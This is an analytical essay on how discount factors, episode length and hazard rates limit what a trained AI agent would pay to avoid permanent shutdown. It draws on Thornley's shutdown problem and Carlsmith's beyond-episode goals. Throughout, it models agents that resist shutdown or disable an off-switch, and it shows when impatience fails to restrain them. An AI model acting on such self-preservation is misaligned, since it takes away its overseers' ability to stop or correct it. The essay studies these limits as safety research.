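# Time discounting and planning horizons in trained AI agents: how much would an agent pay to reduce far-future risk?

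## Discounting, hazard and the three places a planning horizon can come from

Time discounting means giving a later benefit less weight than an equal benefit now. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the standard model of it in 1937, and computer scientists later built the same idea into reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. An agent that discounts has less reason to work for distant gains or to guard against distant dangers, including dangers to itself.

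Take an agent that earns one unit of reward in every period in which it is running. At the end of each period there is a 1% chance that somebody switches it off for good, and from then on it earns nothing. Suppose it could buy a permanent fix that brought this chance down to zero. What would it pay? If it looked only one period ahead it would pay at most a hundredth of a unit, since that is the whole of the expected loss within its view. If it gave every future period equal weight it would pay any finite sum, because the fix turns an expected total of 100 units into an endless stream. The danger and the fix are the same in both cases, and only the weighting of time differs. ("Pay", "care" and "prefer" are shorthand here for patterns in what an agent chooses. The argument does not need a mind behind the choices.)

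An agent that can spend money or effort to keep itself running can also spend it to stop its operators from turning it off. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) argues that patience in an agent trades off against our ability to shut it down. His example is an agent whose goal is to discover facts. If it is patient enough to prefer 101 facts at the second step to 50 facts at the first, then on his assumptions it will also forgo the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step. A more patient agent would forgo more. The theorem behind the example covers agents with complete and transitive preferences (roughly, they can rank any two prospects, and the rankings never run in a circle). It allows for agents that would give something up to cause shutdown as well as agents that would give something up to avoid it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) draws on Thornley's work to point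 out that many agents plausibly expect to achieve more while they are running, and so belong to the second group.

### Reward, return and the discount factor

At each step a reinforcement-learning agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. Its policy is the rule that leads from what it observes to what it does. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow a given step, usually with the later ones scaled down:

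G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 times as much as the same reward now. At 1,000 steps the weight is about 0.00004, so a loss of 1,000 units at that distance counts about as much as a loss of 0.04 units today.

The discount rate is the share of weight lost per step, 1 − γ, or 1% in this case. Usage varies, and the Rose-Hulman course slides (2020) use "discount rate" for γ itself, so a "high discount rate" can mean either great impatience or great patience, depending on the text. If the rate is the share lost, "discounting goes to zero" means that γ goes to 1.

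Engineers often choose a γ below 1 for mathematical reasons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a γ below 1 keeps the return finite in a task that never ends and guarantees that the standard solution methods converge. Ignoring the risk of shutdown, the agent in the example has an infinite return at γ = 1 and a return of 100 at γ = 0.99. A designer who picks 0.99 may therefore have no opinion about how much the future matters.

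That figure of 100 is also the agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps over which rewards still carry much weight. About 37% of the total weight lies beyond it. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* instead defines the horizon as the point where half of the remaining weight has gone, which is 69 steps for γ = 0.99. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lets the reader choose what fraction of the remaining weight to ignore, and ignoring 5% gives a horizon of 299 steps. These definitions differ by a constant multiple, so under all three, cutting the discount rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times as long.

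### How a small hazard compounds

The hazard, h, is the probability in each period of an event that ends all further reward for the agent. If the hazard is constant, the probability of surviving t periods is (1 − h)^t. A 1% hazard therefore leaves about a 37% chance of surviving 100 periods. The chance that the event happens by then is about 63%, rather than the 100% obtained by adding the hazards, because each period's hazard applies only if the agent has survived all the earlier periods.

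| Periods | Survival at 1% hazard | Survival at 0.1% hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |
| 10,000 | practically nil | 0.005% |

Making a constant hazard ten times smaller stretches the survival curve over ten times as many periods, but the probability of survival still approaches zero, however small the hazard is. An agent planning for a very long future can secure it only if the hazard keeps falling.

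The first column of percentages could also serve as a table of discount weights for γ = 0.99, because γ can be read as the probability, at each step, that the episode continues. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) read it this way in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. A distant reward is then worth less because the agent may not be there to collect it. They use a continuous hazard rate λ, where γ = e^(−λ), so γ = 0.99 gives λ ≈ 0.01005, which is close to 1 − γ. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) likewise treats a discounted task as one that stops with probability 1 − γ at every step. The expected stopping time is of the order of 1/(1 − γ), which is the effective horizon.

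This reading lets one estimate γ from the world. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a work on industrial process control, considers a process with hourly steps and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, which gives a γ of about 0.999998. With steps of the same length, a γ of 0.99 would imply an expected life of about four days. One can therefore infer little about a planning horizon from γ without knowing how long a step is, and in reinforcement learning a step may be anything from a fragment of a word to a month of trading.

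There is a catch in treating hazard and discounting as one thing, and it bears directly on what an agent would pay. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) distinguishes two quantities that γ can stand for. One is the time value of reward, where a later unit is worth less merely because it is later; economists call this pure time preference. The other is the risk that something outside the agent's control ends the process. Consider two agents that each earn one unit per period. The first is in no danger and has γ = 0.99, while the second does not discount at all but faces the 1% hazard. Each puts the same value on its future, 100 units. Yet the first has no danger to pay for, and the second would hand over any finite sum for the fix. The same work warns that γ is a constant, whatever the agent does, and so may misdescribe cases in which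 the agent's own actions change the chance of termination. An agent that is deciding whether to buy protection is such a case. If its hazard is already folded into γ, the calculation has ruled out the purchase before it starts, so h and γ need separate symbols. (An agent that does not know its hazard brings in a further complication, since uncertainty of this kind can produce hyperbolic weights, 1/(1 + kt), which fall fast at first and slowly later.)

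### Training discount, episode length and learned time preference

So far γ has described how an agent weighs the future. In practice γ is usually a number in the software that trains the agent, and it is easy to confuse the two meanings. People who call an AI system short-sighted may be referring to any of three separate things: the discount factor in its training objective, the length of its training episodes, or the time preference that its choices reveal after training.

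In the policy-gradient methods that dominate the training of language models, the network first acts for a while. The training code then records the rewards, uses the discount factor γ to compute the return that followed each action, and adjusts the network's parameters so that actions followed by a high return become more likely. After many rounds, the result is a set of parameters that turn observations into actions. γ was a constant in the code that computed the adjustments, and the network need not contain it anywhere. In some other methods, γ leaves a clearer trace in the network, because they train it to estimate discounted returns and then pick the action with the highest estimate. Even there, γ is the designer's choice about a training target, and how the system behaves in new surroundings remains an open question.

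γ can also be present in training and make no difference to the result. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) contains a theorem on fixed-length episodes with a single reward at the end. Discounting multiplies the return of every policy by the same number, so the best policy at γ = 0.9 is also the best at γ = 1. The picture changes if success can end the episode early, because discounting then favours policies that succeed sooner, even at some cost in how often they succeed. To keep this distortion below one percentage point in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the paper's bound asks for a γ of about 0.99999. Whether a given γ pushes towards haste thus depends on how the episodes end.

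An episode is the activity over which the training code adds up rewards for one update. For a language model it is usually a single response, from the first token (a word or piece of a word) to a marker that ends the text or to a maximum length. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such training, reports that nearly all frameworks set the discount factor γ to 1. The usual reward is one score at the end, for instance for a correct answer. With γ = 0.99, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens would count for about 0.004% as much as an immediate one. So for most language models the discount rate in the training objective is already zero, and γ does not make them impatient.

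The episode still ends, though, and nothing that happens afterward can affect the update. Suppose the one-unit agent trains at γ = 1 in episodes of 50 periods, so that period 50 counts in full and later periods not at all. If the agent adopted this rule as its own, then unlike a discounter it would weigh every period up to the boundary equally and ignore everything after it.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives a reason to doubt that the agent would adopt the rule as its own. A model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes could learn the goal "maximise gold coins in the next ten minutes" or "maximise gold coins over all time", and both might earn the same reward in training. Carlsmith calls the second a beyond-episode goal. Training updates depend only on the ten minutes, so they don't directly push the model towards caring about later coins, but they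 needn't push against it either. He offers humans as a rough precedent, since evolution has run for only a few billion years, yet some people care about what happens in a trillion years. This example shows that short training can produce a long-term goal, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often this happens.

Carlsmith also cautions against trusting the word "episode". He is concerned with the span of consequences to which the updates are actually sensitive, which may differ from the unit that engineers find natural, such as a game or a conversation. The length of training limits this span. If training runs from January to July, no update can have responded to a consequence more than six months after the action.

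The learned time preference is how the trained agent weighs sooner against later outcomes, as revealed by its choices. It is the one that determines how much the agent would give up to reduce far-future risk. Thornley specifies that his theorems concern an agent that has already been trained, whereas the reward function is part of the training. However, one remedy he considers uses the reward to shape the agent's time preference. Developers could train agents on a time-discounted reward, hoping to get impatient agents that would not give up much to avoid shutdown. He finds the idea promising but notes that impatience also makes an agent less useful. The remedy also requires that a discount in the reward produce a matching discount in the agent.

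Researchers have to infer this preference from behaviour, because nobody can read it off the training settings, and behaviour is ambiguous. A system that takes a small reward now over a large one later may give the later reward little weight, or it may have failed to think that far ahead. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) fit a model that allows for both possibilities to the choices of language-model agents in three cooperation games. One parameter is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Another is the probability that the agent considers only the next step on a given move. When the discount factor is zero, the two explanations are equivalent, so an observer could easily mistake poor planning for impatience. An observer could also mistake planning ability for patience. An agent that can carry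 out a task lasting many hours has shown that it can plan that far ahead, but it may still care little about what happens after the task is done.

Two questions remain about the agent with the 1% hazard. The first is whether a discount in training, a short episode or a learned impatience caps what it would spend on safety in the far future. The second is whether that cap disappears if developers train the agent on longer and longer tasks. A formula can answer the first question if the agent's discount factor is known. For a trained network that factor is uncertain, and the answer to the second question depends on whether training on longer tasks changes it.

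## How exponential discounting limits what an agent pays for safety

If an agent gives a reward t periods away the weight γᵗ, we can find the most reward it would give up for safety by comparing two sums of discounted rewards, one with the danger and one without. Philosophers have already worked out most of the mathematics. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calculates the value of lowering the risk of human extinction by adding up the value of human lives over successive centuries. He makes no claim about what an AI system would give up to keep itself running, but the same mathematics applies if we replace human welfare with reward and extinction with permanent shutdown.

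### Without discounting: the Simple Model

Thorstad starts from a model that Ord (2014) used in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* to argue that the value of reducing existential risk is "large, but not overwhelming". This model, which Thorstad calls the Simple Model, assumes that every period the agent survives has the same value v, that the hazard h is constant, and that nothing of value follows the catastrophe.

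To collect the reward of period i, the agent has to survive i rounds of danger, and the probability of that is (1 − h)^i. Its expected total reward is therefore

V = v[(1 − h) + (1 − h)² + (1 − h)³ + …] = v(1 − h)/h

With h at 1% this comes to 99v. (The one-unit agent of the earlier example could expect 100 units because it earned its reward before it faced the danger. In the Simple Model the danger comes first.)

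Suppose the agent can buy protection that cuts the hazard by a fraction f, from h to (1 − f)h, for the coming period only. This raises its chance of surviving the period by fh. If it survives, it collects v and still has V ahead of it, for a total of v + V = v/h. The protection is therefore worth fh × v/h = fv, which does not depend on h. Halving a 20% hazard for one period is worth half of v, and so is halving a 2% hazard. When the hazard is higher, the protection adds more to the agent's chance of survival, but the future it can expect is proportionally shorter. Complete safety is worth no more than v for one period and no more than Nv for N periods.

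Measured in percentage points, a reduction is worth even less when the hazard is high. Cutting the hazard from 20% to 19% for one period is worth 0.05v, whereas cutting it from 2% to 1% is worth 0.5v. Thorstad's main point about humanity is likewise that the more pessimistic people are about extinction, the less they should value a given reduction in this century's risk.

Protection that lasts is a different matter. If the agent can cut the hazard by the fraction f in every period to come, the gain is

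(f/(1 − f)) × (v/h)

At a 1% hazard, permanently halving the hazard is worth 100v, removing 90% of it is worth 900v, and removing 99% is worth 9,900v. The gain has no upper bound as f, the fraction of the hazard removed, approaches 1. Sittler (2018) uses the same model in *The expected value of the long-term future* and derives the marginal value of increasing f as v/((1 − f)²h), which means that removing the last part of the hazard is worth far more than removing the first.

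Thorstad doubts that this matters much for humanity. At a hazard of 20% per century, a 10% cut in every future century is worth only five-ninths of v, and he knows of no measure that would permanently remove all the risk. An AI system may be better able to reduce one particular danger, since disabling an off-switch could remove a source of hazard for a long time in one step. Other sources, such as hardware failure, would remain.

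### Adding a discount factor

The Simple Model contains no γ. The formulas with γ below, and the figures computed from them, extend the model using elementary algebra and do not come from Thorstad's paper.

Discounting multiplies the reward of period i by γ^i, on top of the probability of surviving to collect it. The expected total becomes

V = γv(1 − h)/(1 − γ(1 − h))

With no hazard at all the agent would have γv/(1 − γ). Subtracting one from the other gives the value of removing the hazard for ever:

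γvh/((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − h)))

This is always less than γv/(1 − γ), because the agent's future has some value even if the danger remains. The limit holds for any danger and any fix, since the agent can't lose more than everything it expects to receive. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 99v.

Removing the hazard for one period is worth γvh/(1 − γ(1 − h)), which is about half of v when γ = 0.99 and h = 1%. Removing it permanently is worth 1/(1 − γ) times as much, a multiple equal to the effective horizon. Removing it for N periods is worth a fraction 1 − γ^N of the value of removing it permanently, regardless of h. For an agent with γ = 0.99, 299 periods of protection are therefore worth 95% as much as permanent protection.

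An agent that earns v per period may be unable to hand over hundreds of times v at once. It could instead give up a share s of its income in every period. The largest share it would accept leaves it exactly as well off as it was with the danger:

(1 − s) × γv/(1 − γ) = γv(1 − h)/(1 − γ(1 − h))

Solving for s gives h/(1 − γ(1 − h)). The table applies the formulas at a hazard of 1% per period.

| γ | Future with the hazard | Future without it (the ceiling) | Largest single payment | Largest share of income, for ever |
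|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.2v | 9v | 0.8v | 9% |
| 0.99 | 49v | 99v | 50v | 50% |
| 0.999 | 90v | 999v | 909v | 91% |
| 0.9999 | 98v | 9,999v | 9,901v | 99% |
| 1 | 99v | no limit | no limit | any share below 100% |

The share of its income that an agent would give up to remove a hazard h is close to h/(h + (1 − γ)), where 1 − γ is the discount rate. The share therefore depends on how large the hazard is relative to the discount rate, and is about half when the two are equal. A very patient agent with γ = 0.99999 would give up 91% of its income to remove a hazard of one in ten thousand. An impatient agent with γ = 0.9 would give up the same share to remove a hazard of 50%. Discounting thus does little to reduce the payment when shutdown is likely and close, which matters to anyone relying on impatience to keep an agent from resisting shutdown.

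### How the agent pays, and whether the money works

The discount rate may not matter when an agent pays for safety out of future income. In *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, Ord considers a society that can develop a risky technology. The society survives the attempt with probability s, and if it survives, everyone's welfare is k times higher from then on. The gamble breaks even at s = 1/k whatever the discount rate, because discounting shrinks the possible gain and the possible loss by the same proportion.

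The same cancellation applies when an agent buys one period of safety with a permanent share of its income. At a 1% hazard, it would give up 1% of its income forever whether its γ is 0.9 or 0.9999, because a lower γ reduces the value of the income it protects and the income it gives up by the same proportion. In the table, the share does depend on γ because the cost stays level while the benefit grows, as the chance that the agent would otherwise have been shut down rises every period. Discounting has the largest effect when the agent has to pay now for a later benefit.

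All these figures are also upper limits, because they assume that the fix is certain to work and that losing its last unit of income is no worse for the agent than losing its first. The second assumption suits an agent that simply adds up reward, but it describes people poorly. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) relaxes both assumptions in a model of human spending. A representative person decides how much to consume and how much to spend on reducing a single extinction risk at the end of a period. More spending is worthwhile until the welfare lost from one more dollar spent today equals the resulting fall in risk multiplied by the discounted value of the future. As consumption falls, each further dollar spent reduces welfare by more.

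In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and the annual discount factor is 0.99. With no weight on future generations, it is best to spend 15.8% of output over ten years. When the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, he finds that the best amount can be zero. Barro (2009) estimates a permanent payment of the kind in the last column of the table. In *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs*, he calculates that society would give up around 20% of GDP each year to eliminate rare economic disasters.

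### Dangers that lie far ahead

Now let the danger begin in period T. The most that any safety measure could do is turn a future with no reward from T onward into one with full reward. The present value of that is

γ^T v + γ^(T+1) v + … = γ^T v/(1 − γ)

At T = 1,000 this bound is 0.004v for γ = 0.99 and 368v for γ = 0.999. Cutting the discount rate to a tenth raises the bound by a factor of about 85,000, while the ceiling for dangers that start at once rises only tenfold. The bound for distant dangers is so sensitive to γ that an error in the third decimal place can turn an agent that would ignore a threat into one that would spend several hundred periods' income on it.

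In Ord's human example, with a pure discount rate of 1% per year, damages that begin in 500 years and continue for a billion years count for less than one year of the same damages today. This is consistent with the formula, which gives a bound of 0.66v for γ = 0.99 and T = 500, even if the damages never end.

The bound applies to what the agent would pay today. As the danger comes closer, its weight rises. An agent with γ = 0.99 that would pay at most 0.004v against a danger 1,000 periods away would pay up to 37v when it is 100 periods away, and up to 90v when it is 10 periods away. An exponential discounter can foresee this and has no quarrel with it: waiting until the threat is near is part of its plan. So discounting rules out large early payments but allows large late ones. It makes the most difference to dangers that the agent can only prevent far in advance. (A fixed time limit would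 be harsher, since safety beyond it would be worth nothing to the agent, however cheap.)

### Why a discounting agent stops buying safety

Once the worst of the danger has passed, whether the agent would keep paying to make itself safer depends on how its hazard compares with its discount rate. The next table shows what its whole future is worth at different hazards, each constant forever.

| Hazard per period | Value of the future at γ = 0.99 | Value of the future without discounting |
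|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.2v | 9v |
| 1% | 49.3v | 99v |
| 0.1% | 90.0v | 999v |
| 0.01% | 98.0v | 9,999v |
| 0.001% | 98.9v | 99,999v |
| None | 99v | no limit |

At high hazards the two agents are nearly alike, because both expect to be gone before discounting has much effect. They diverge at about 1%, where the hazard equals the discount rate. Cutting the hazard from 1% to 0.1% is worth about 41v to the discounting agent, the next tenfold cut is worth 8v, and the one after that is worth 0.9v. Eliminating all the remaining hazard is then worth 0.1v. For the agent that does not discount, every tenfold cut is worth ten times as much as the one before.

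The slopes of the two columns give the value of a small permanent cut per unit of hazard removed, which is γv/(1 − γ(1 − h))² with discounting and v/h² without it. Without discounting, this value grows without limit as h falls, and halving h quadruples it. With discounting, it levels off at γv/(1 − γ)². Once h is far below 1 − γ, further cuts hardly change the denominator, so each is worth roughly its size multiplied by that constant. The total value of removing the remaining hazard therefore shrinks towards zero as h does.

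A discounting agent therefore reaches a point where further safety is not worthwhile. With γ = 0.99 and a hazard of 0.01% per period, it would give up at most about one period's reward to be safe for ever, and if the fix requires more than that, it will spend its effort on something else. An agent that does not discount never reaches this point, as long as some permanent reduction in the hazard is still available for a finite amount of reward. This difference seems more important than the size of any single sacrifice, because an agent that keeps finding further safety worthwhile has a lasting reason to acquire more resources and control.

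The hazard level at which an agent stops paying for more safety depends on γ, however. An agent with γ = 0.9999 has a discount rate of 0.01%, and it would give up half its income to remove a hazard of the same size. The less patient agent in the table would pay almost nothing to remove that hazard.

### When the hazard changes over time

So far the hazard has been constant. If the agent faces danger now and safety later, that future safety is worth less today, even to a perfectly patient agent, because the agent may not survive to benefit from it. The bound of 368v for γ = 0.999 and a benefit that begins in period 1,000 assumes that the agent is certain to survive until then. If the agent first has to survive 999 periods at a 1% hazard, the bound falls to about 0.016v. Even an agent with γ = 1 would give up only about 0.43v for a fix that cuts the hazard from 1% to 0.01% from period 1,000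 onward.

Thorstad illustrates the effect with two cases. In the first, a person has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend and can expect a long and happy life afterward, so it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving the weekend. In the second, the 20% daily risk lasts a year. That person is almost certain to die before the year ends, and would do better to make the remaining days pleasant.

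He then works out the general case, in which N perilous periods are followed by a much lower hazard. Suppose the hazard is 20% during the perilous periods and 0.1% afterward. Cutting the present period's hazard by a tenth is then worth 16v if N = 2, 0.4v if N = 20, and only 0.1v if N = 50, which is the figure in the Simple Model. A short crisis followed by a safe future therefore justifies a payment far above v, the usual limit for one period's protection.

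Discounting with γ = 0.99 reduces the payment from 16v to about 1.4v. If the later hazard is 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the payment rises to 160v without discounting but only to 1.6v with it, because the discounting agent already valued its future at close to the most that γ allows.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad's papers, argues that the constant hazard rate is the weak assumption in his model. Even a rate of 0.1% per year all but rules out humanity surviving 10,000 years, which is far too pessimistic according to the reply. Some dangers, such as the arrival of a much more capable AI system, may be transitions that humanity has to get through only once. The hazard rate is also uncertain, and the reply gives a five or ten per cent probability that some development will secure humanity's long-term survival.

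The objection is powerful against an agent that does not discount. If there is a 5% chance that all danger ends after the present period, the expected value of its future has no limit, and there is no limit to what it would give up to survive the period. The modest figure of fv depended on the hazard lasting forever. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% hazard, the same 5% chance raises the value of complete safety for one period from 0.50v to 0.52v. Even if the agent were certain that all danger would end after this period, the value would be 0.99v. The limit set by γ therefore holds when the hazard is uncertain, as long as the agent's γ is fixed.

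### When growth removes the cap

A rising v is a bigger problem for the cap. If the reward the agent can earn grows by a fraction g each period and there is no hazard, the weight on period i is (γ(1 + g))^i, so the agent behaves as if its discount factor were γ(1 + g). With γ = 0.99, growth of 1% per period gives an effective factor of 0.9999 and raises the cap from 99v to 9,999v. At slightly more than 1.01% growth, the effective factor reaches 1 and there is no longer a cap.

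Sittler derives the corresponding condition for growth and hazard, (1 − h)(1 + g) = 1. At that growth rate, every future period adds the same expected value, so the total rises in proportion to the number of periods counted. If the agent also discounts, some growth rates give its future a finite value with the hazard and an infinite value without it. At γ = 0.99, h = 1% and growth of 1.5%, its future is worth about 191v with the hazard, yet the agent would give up any finite amount to remove the hazard. A discount that limits what the agent would pay for safety at constant reward can therefore fail to do so if the agent's opportunities grow faster than it discounts.

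Slower growth in value raises the limit on the total but does not remove it. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, shows this by comparing each term of the sum with the one before. If value grows as any fixed power of elapsed time, the ratio between one period's value and the previous period's tends to 1, so any constant proportional loss from hazard eventually outweighs the growth and the total stays finite. The proof fails if value grows exponentially without a cap or if the hazard decays exponentially to zero. A constant γ below 1 has the same effect as a constant hazard, so the total under power growth is finite even when there is no hazard.

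The table compares Thorstad's undiscounted figures for a 10% cut in one period's hazard with the most an agent with γ = 0.99 would pay for anything.

| How v grows | 10% cut at a 20% hazard, no discounting | 10% cut at a 0.2% hazard, no discounting | Ceiling on any payment at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.1v | 0.1v | 99v |
| With time | 0.5v | 50v | 9,900v |
| With time squared | 4.5v | 49,950v | about 2 million v |
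| With time cubed | 60.5v | about 75 million v | about 590 million v |
| By 1% per period | 0.1v | no limit | 9,999v |
| By 2% per period | 0.1v | no limit | no limit |

The ceilings under quadratic and cubic growth are finite only in a technical sense. No realistic price for safety would come near them.

Endless exponential growth is implausible, at least for a civilisation. Sittler notes that it is impossible under known physics and that long-run growth can be cubic at best, as settlement spreads outward in a sphere. Thorstad calculates that 2.1% annual growth would bring output per person above 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. But even temporary growth can make the cap useless in practice. If v grows by 2% per period for 1,000 periods and then stays level, the ceiling at γ = 0.99 rises from 99v to about 3.5 million v. For a software agent whose periods last seconds or minutes, 1,000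 periods may take less than a day.

Whether v can grow depends on what the agent values. If each period's reward is a score between 0 and 1, v cannot exceed 1, and an agent that already scores 0.5 can at most double its ceiling. An agent that values the number of facts it discovers, like the one in Thornley's example, has no such built-in limit. It could use its early findings to build better instruments and discover more in every later period. If its discoveries grow by more than about 1% per period for long enough, a γ of 0.99 will not keep it from giving up a great deal to stay switched on.

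## Hyperbolic discounting and discounting that comes from risk itself

The hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + kt) often fit the choices of people, monkeys, rats and pigeons better than the exponential weights γᵗ. An agent that uses hyperbolic weights can put a high value on safety in the very distant future and still never give up any reward to secure it.

### What an unknown hazard does to the weights

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, derived both curves from risk. Take an agent that discounts only because it may not survive to collect its rewards. A known, constant hazard λ gives it the exponential weights e^(−λt). Now let the hazard be constant but unknown. The agent then has to average e^(−λt) over all the values λ might have, giving each the probability it assigns to it. With an exponential prior, p(λ) = (1/k)e^(−λ/k), small hazards are more probable than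 large ones and the average hazard is k. The average chance of survival is

∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

The curve flattens because the low hazards come to dominate the average. With k = 0.01, the agent expects a hazard of 1% per period but gives about a 9.5% probability to a hazard below 0.1%. If the hazard is that low, the agent has at least a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 periods. The possibility of such a low hazard accounts for much of the weight the agent puts on rewards that far ahead, and an agent certain of a 1% hazard rules it out.

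| Periods ahead | Hyperbolic weight, k = 0.01 | Exponential weight with the same initial rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.00005 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | practically nil |

The two agents are hard to tell apart over ten periods. At 1,000 periods, the hyperbolic agent's weight is about 2,000 times the exponential agent's, so we can learn little from a test with short delays about how an agent would treat a far-future risk.

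### A sum without a limit

Suppose for now that 1/(1 + kt) is simply how the agent weighs the future, and that its survival is otherwise assured. If it receives reward v per period, the first N periods are worth roughly (v/k) × ln(1 + kN). For k = 0.01, that is about 240v for the first thousand periods, 920v for the first million and 1,610v for the first billion. The total grows ever more slowly, but without limit. A danger that would end all reward a million periods from now therefore threatens an infinite loss, and the agent would give up any finite amount today to remove it, whereas with γ = 0.99 it would give up at most 99v.

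The lack of a ceiling is a fragile result because the logarithm grows so slowly. If the agent also faces an irreducible hazard of one in 10,000 per period, its whole future is worth about 410v. Making that hazard a hundred times smaller raises the value only to about 860v.

Whether the future has finite value also depends on the exact shape of the discount curve. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) considers a wider family of beliefs about the hazard, the gamma distributions, which give discount weights of the form 1/(1 + t/β)^α. The larger α is, the less probability the agent gives to hazards close to zero. The paper proves that a bounded stream of reward has finite value if α is above 1, and that a steady income has infinite value if α is 1 or below. Sozou's formula has α equal to 1. With the average hazard held at 1%, the future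 is worth about 1,100v if α = 1.1 and about 200v if α = 2. So a steady income has infinite value under the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + kt), but would have finite value under a slightly steeper curve that might fit the same choices equally well.

### Why the agent may never pay

Suppose an agent that discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.1 can buy a safety measure that costs 6 now and brings a benefit of 10 in ten periods. The benefit is worth 10/(1 + 1) = 5 today, so the agent refuses. If the same purchase is 50 periods away, the cost is worth 6/(1 + 5) = 1.0 today and the benefit, 60 periods away, is worth 10/(1 + 6) = 1.43, so the agent approves. But when the 50 periods have passed, the cost is 6 and the benefit is worth 5 again, so the agent refuses. With these numbers, it favours the purchase only when the payment is more than five periods away.

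Economists call this a preference reversal. An exponential discounter would make the same choice about a purchase today as about one 50 periods away. It would buy if γ¹⁰ were above 0.6, or γ above about 0.95.

Preference reversals can also keep an agent from acting on its unlimited willingness to pay. Suppose that permanent protection costs 6 and adds 0.58 to the agent's expected reward in every later period. At k = 0.1 the benefits have an infinite sum, so the agent would much rather buy now than never. But buying next period instead lowers the weighted cost from 6 to 5.45, a saving of 0.55, and forfeits one period's benefit, worth 0.53. The best plan is therefore to buy next period. When that period arrives, the same calculation gives the same result, so the agent never buys protection that it values without limit. An exponential discounter that gives the next period the same weight (γ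 = 0.91) would value the protection at 5.8, less than its cost, so it wouldn't buy either.

This restrains the agent only if it can put off the purchase. If the offer had been open for only one period, the hyperbolic agent would have bought at either 6 or 6,000. A single chance to permanently disable an off-switch would be such an offer.

### Which discounting keeps to its plans

The economist Robert Strotz noticed that many people set money aside for Christmas early in the year and then spend it on summer holidays. Some lock the money in an account they cannot touch to keep themselves from spending it. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), he proved that if weights depend only on how far away a reward is, only exponential discounting is time-consistent, meaning that the agent will still want to follow its earlier plan later. The ranking of two rewards is sure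 to stay the same as both draw nearer only if their relative weight stays constant, which requires every period of delay to shrink a weight by the same factor.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, dropped the assumption that only the delay counts. Their agent may use a different list of weights at each age. Write d(k, t) for the weight that it gives at age k to a reward arriving on date t. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if

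d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every date t from k onward

where α(k) is some positive number for each age. In words, the agent may rescale all its weights as it gets older, but the ratio between the weights of any two future dates must stay as it was at the start. If the ratio did change, one could construct a choice between two rewards on those dates that the agent would decide one way early on and the other way later. Strotz's theorem follows as a special case.

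An agent that gives full weight to every date up to a fixed deadline and none afterward passes this test. An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead fails it, because its deadline moves forward with each step. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent that looks two steps ahead can stop at any time to collect a reward that rises with waiting, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. A slightly better reward is always one step further on, so the agent keeps waiting and never collects anything. Small departures from consistency do much less harm. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss by the total amount by which the weights shift over time, so rounding errors in an exponential discounter's weights are harmless.

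All of these failures assume that the agent doesn't foresee its own reversals. Lattimore and Hutter also consider an agent that knows exactly how its discount weights will change. It can treat its later selves as other players in a game, predict how each will respond, and choose its best action accordingly. Lattimore and Hutter prove that there is always a policy all the selves can settle on, though there may be several with different rewards.

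With this reasoning, the agent no longer puts off the protection that costs 6 indefinitely. Waiting one period is slightly better than buying now, but waiting two is slightly worse (it saves 1.00 and forfeits 1.01). The agent's successive selves can therefore settle on buying in either odd or even periods, and in both cases it has protection within one period. In the 50-period example, foresight would also lead the agent to pay up to 0.43 today for a device that forces its later self to go through with the purchase. A developer who relies on procrastination to keep an agent from investing in its own survival is therefore assuming that the agent will fail to predict its own behaviour, which seems unwise with a capable planner.

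### Agents that become more patient with age

Lattimore and Hutter's condition allows an agent to be short-sighted when young, far-sighted when old, and time-consistent throughout. One example is power discounting, which gives a reward on date t a weight of t^(−β), where β is above 1 and dates are counted from the start of the agent's life. The delay needed to halve a weight is then proportional to the agent's age. With β = 2, the agent would pay at most about 100v for anything at age 100, close to the ceiling for γ = 0.99, and at most about 10,000v at age 10,000. Its preferences between any two dates stay the same as it ages. A developer who measured its patience early and assumed a constant γ would badly underestimate what it would later pay.

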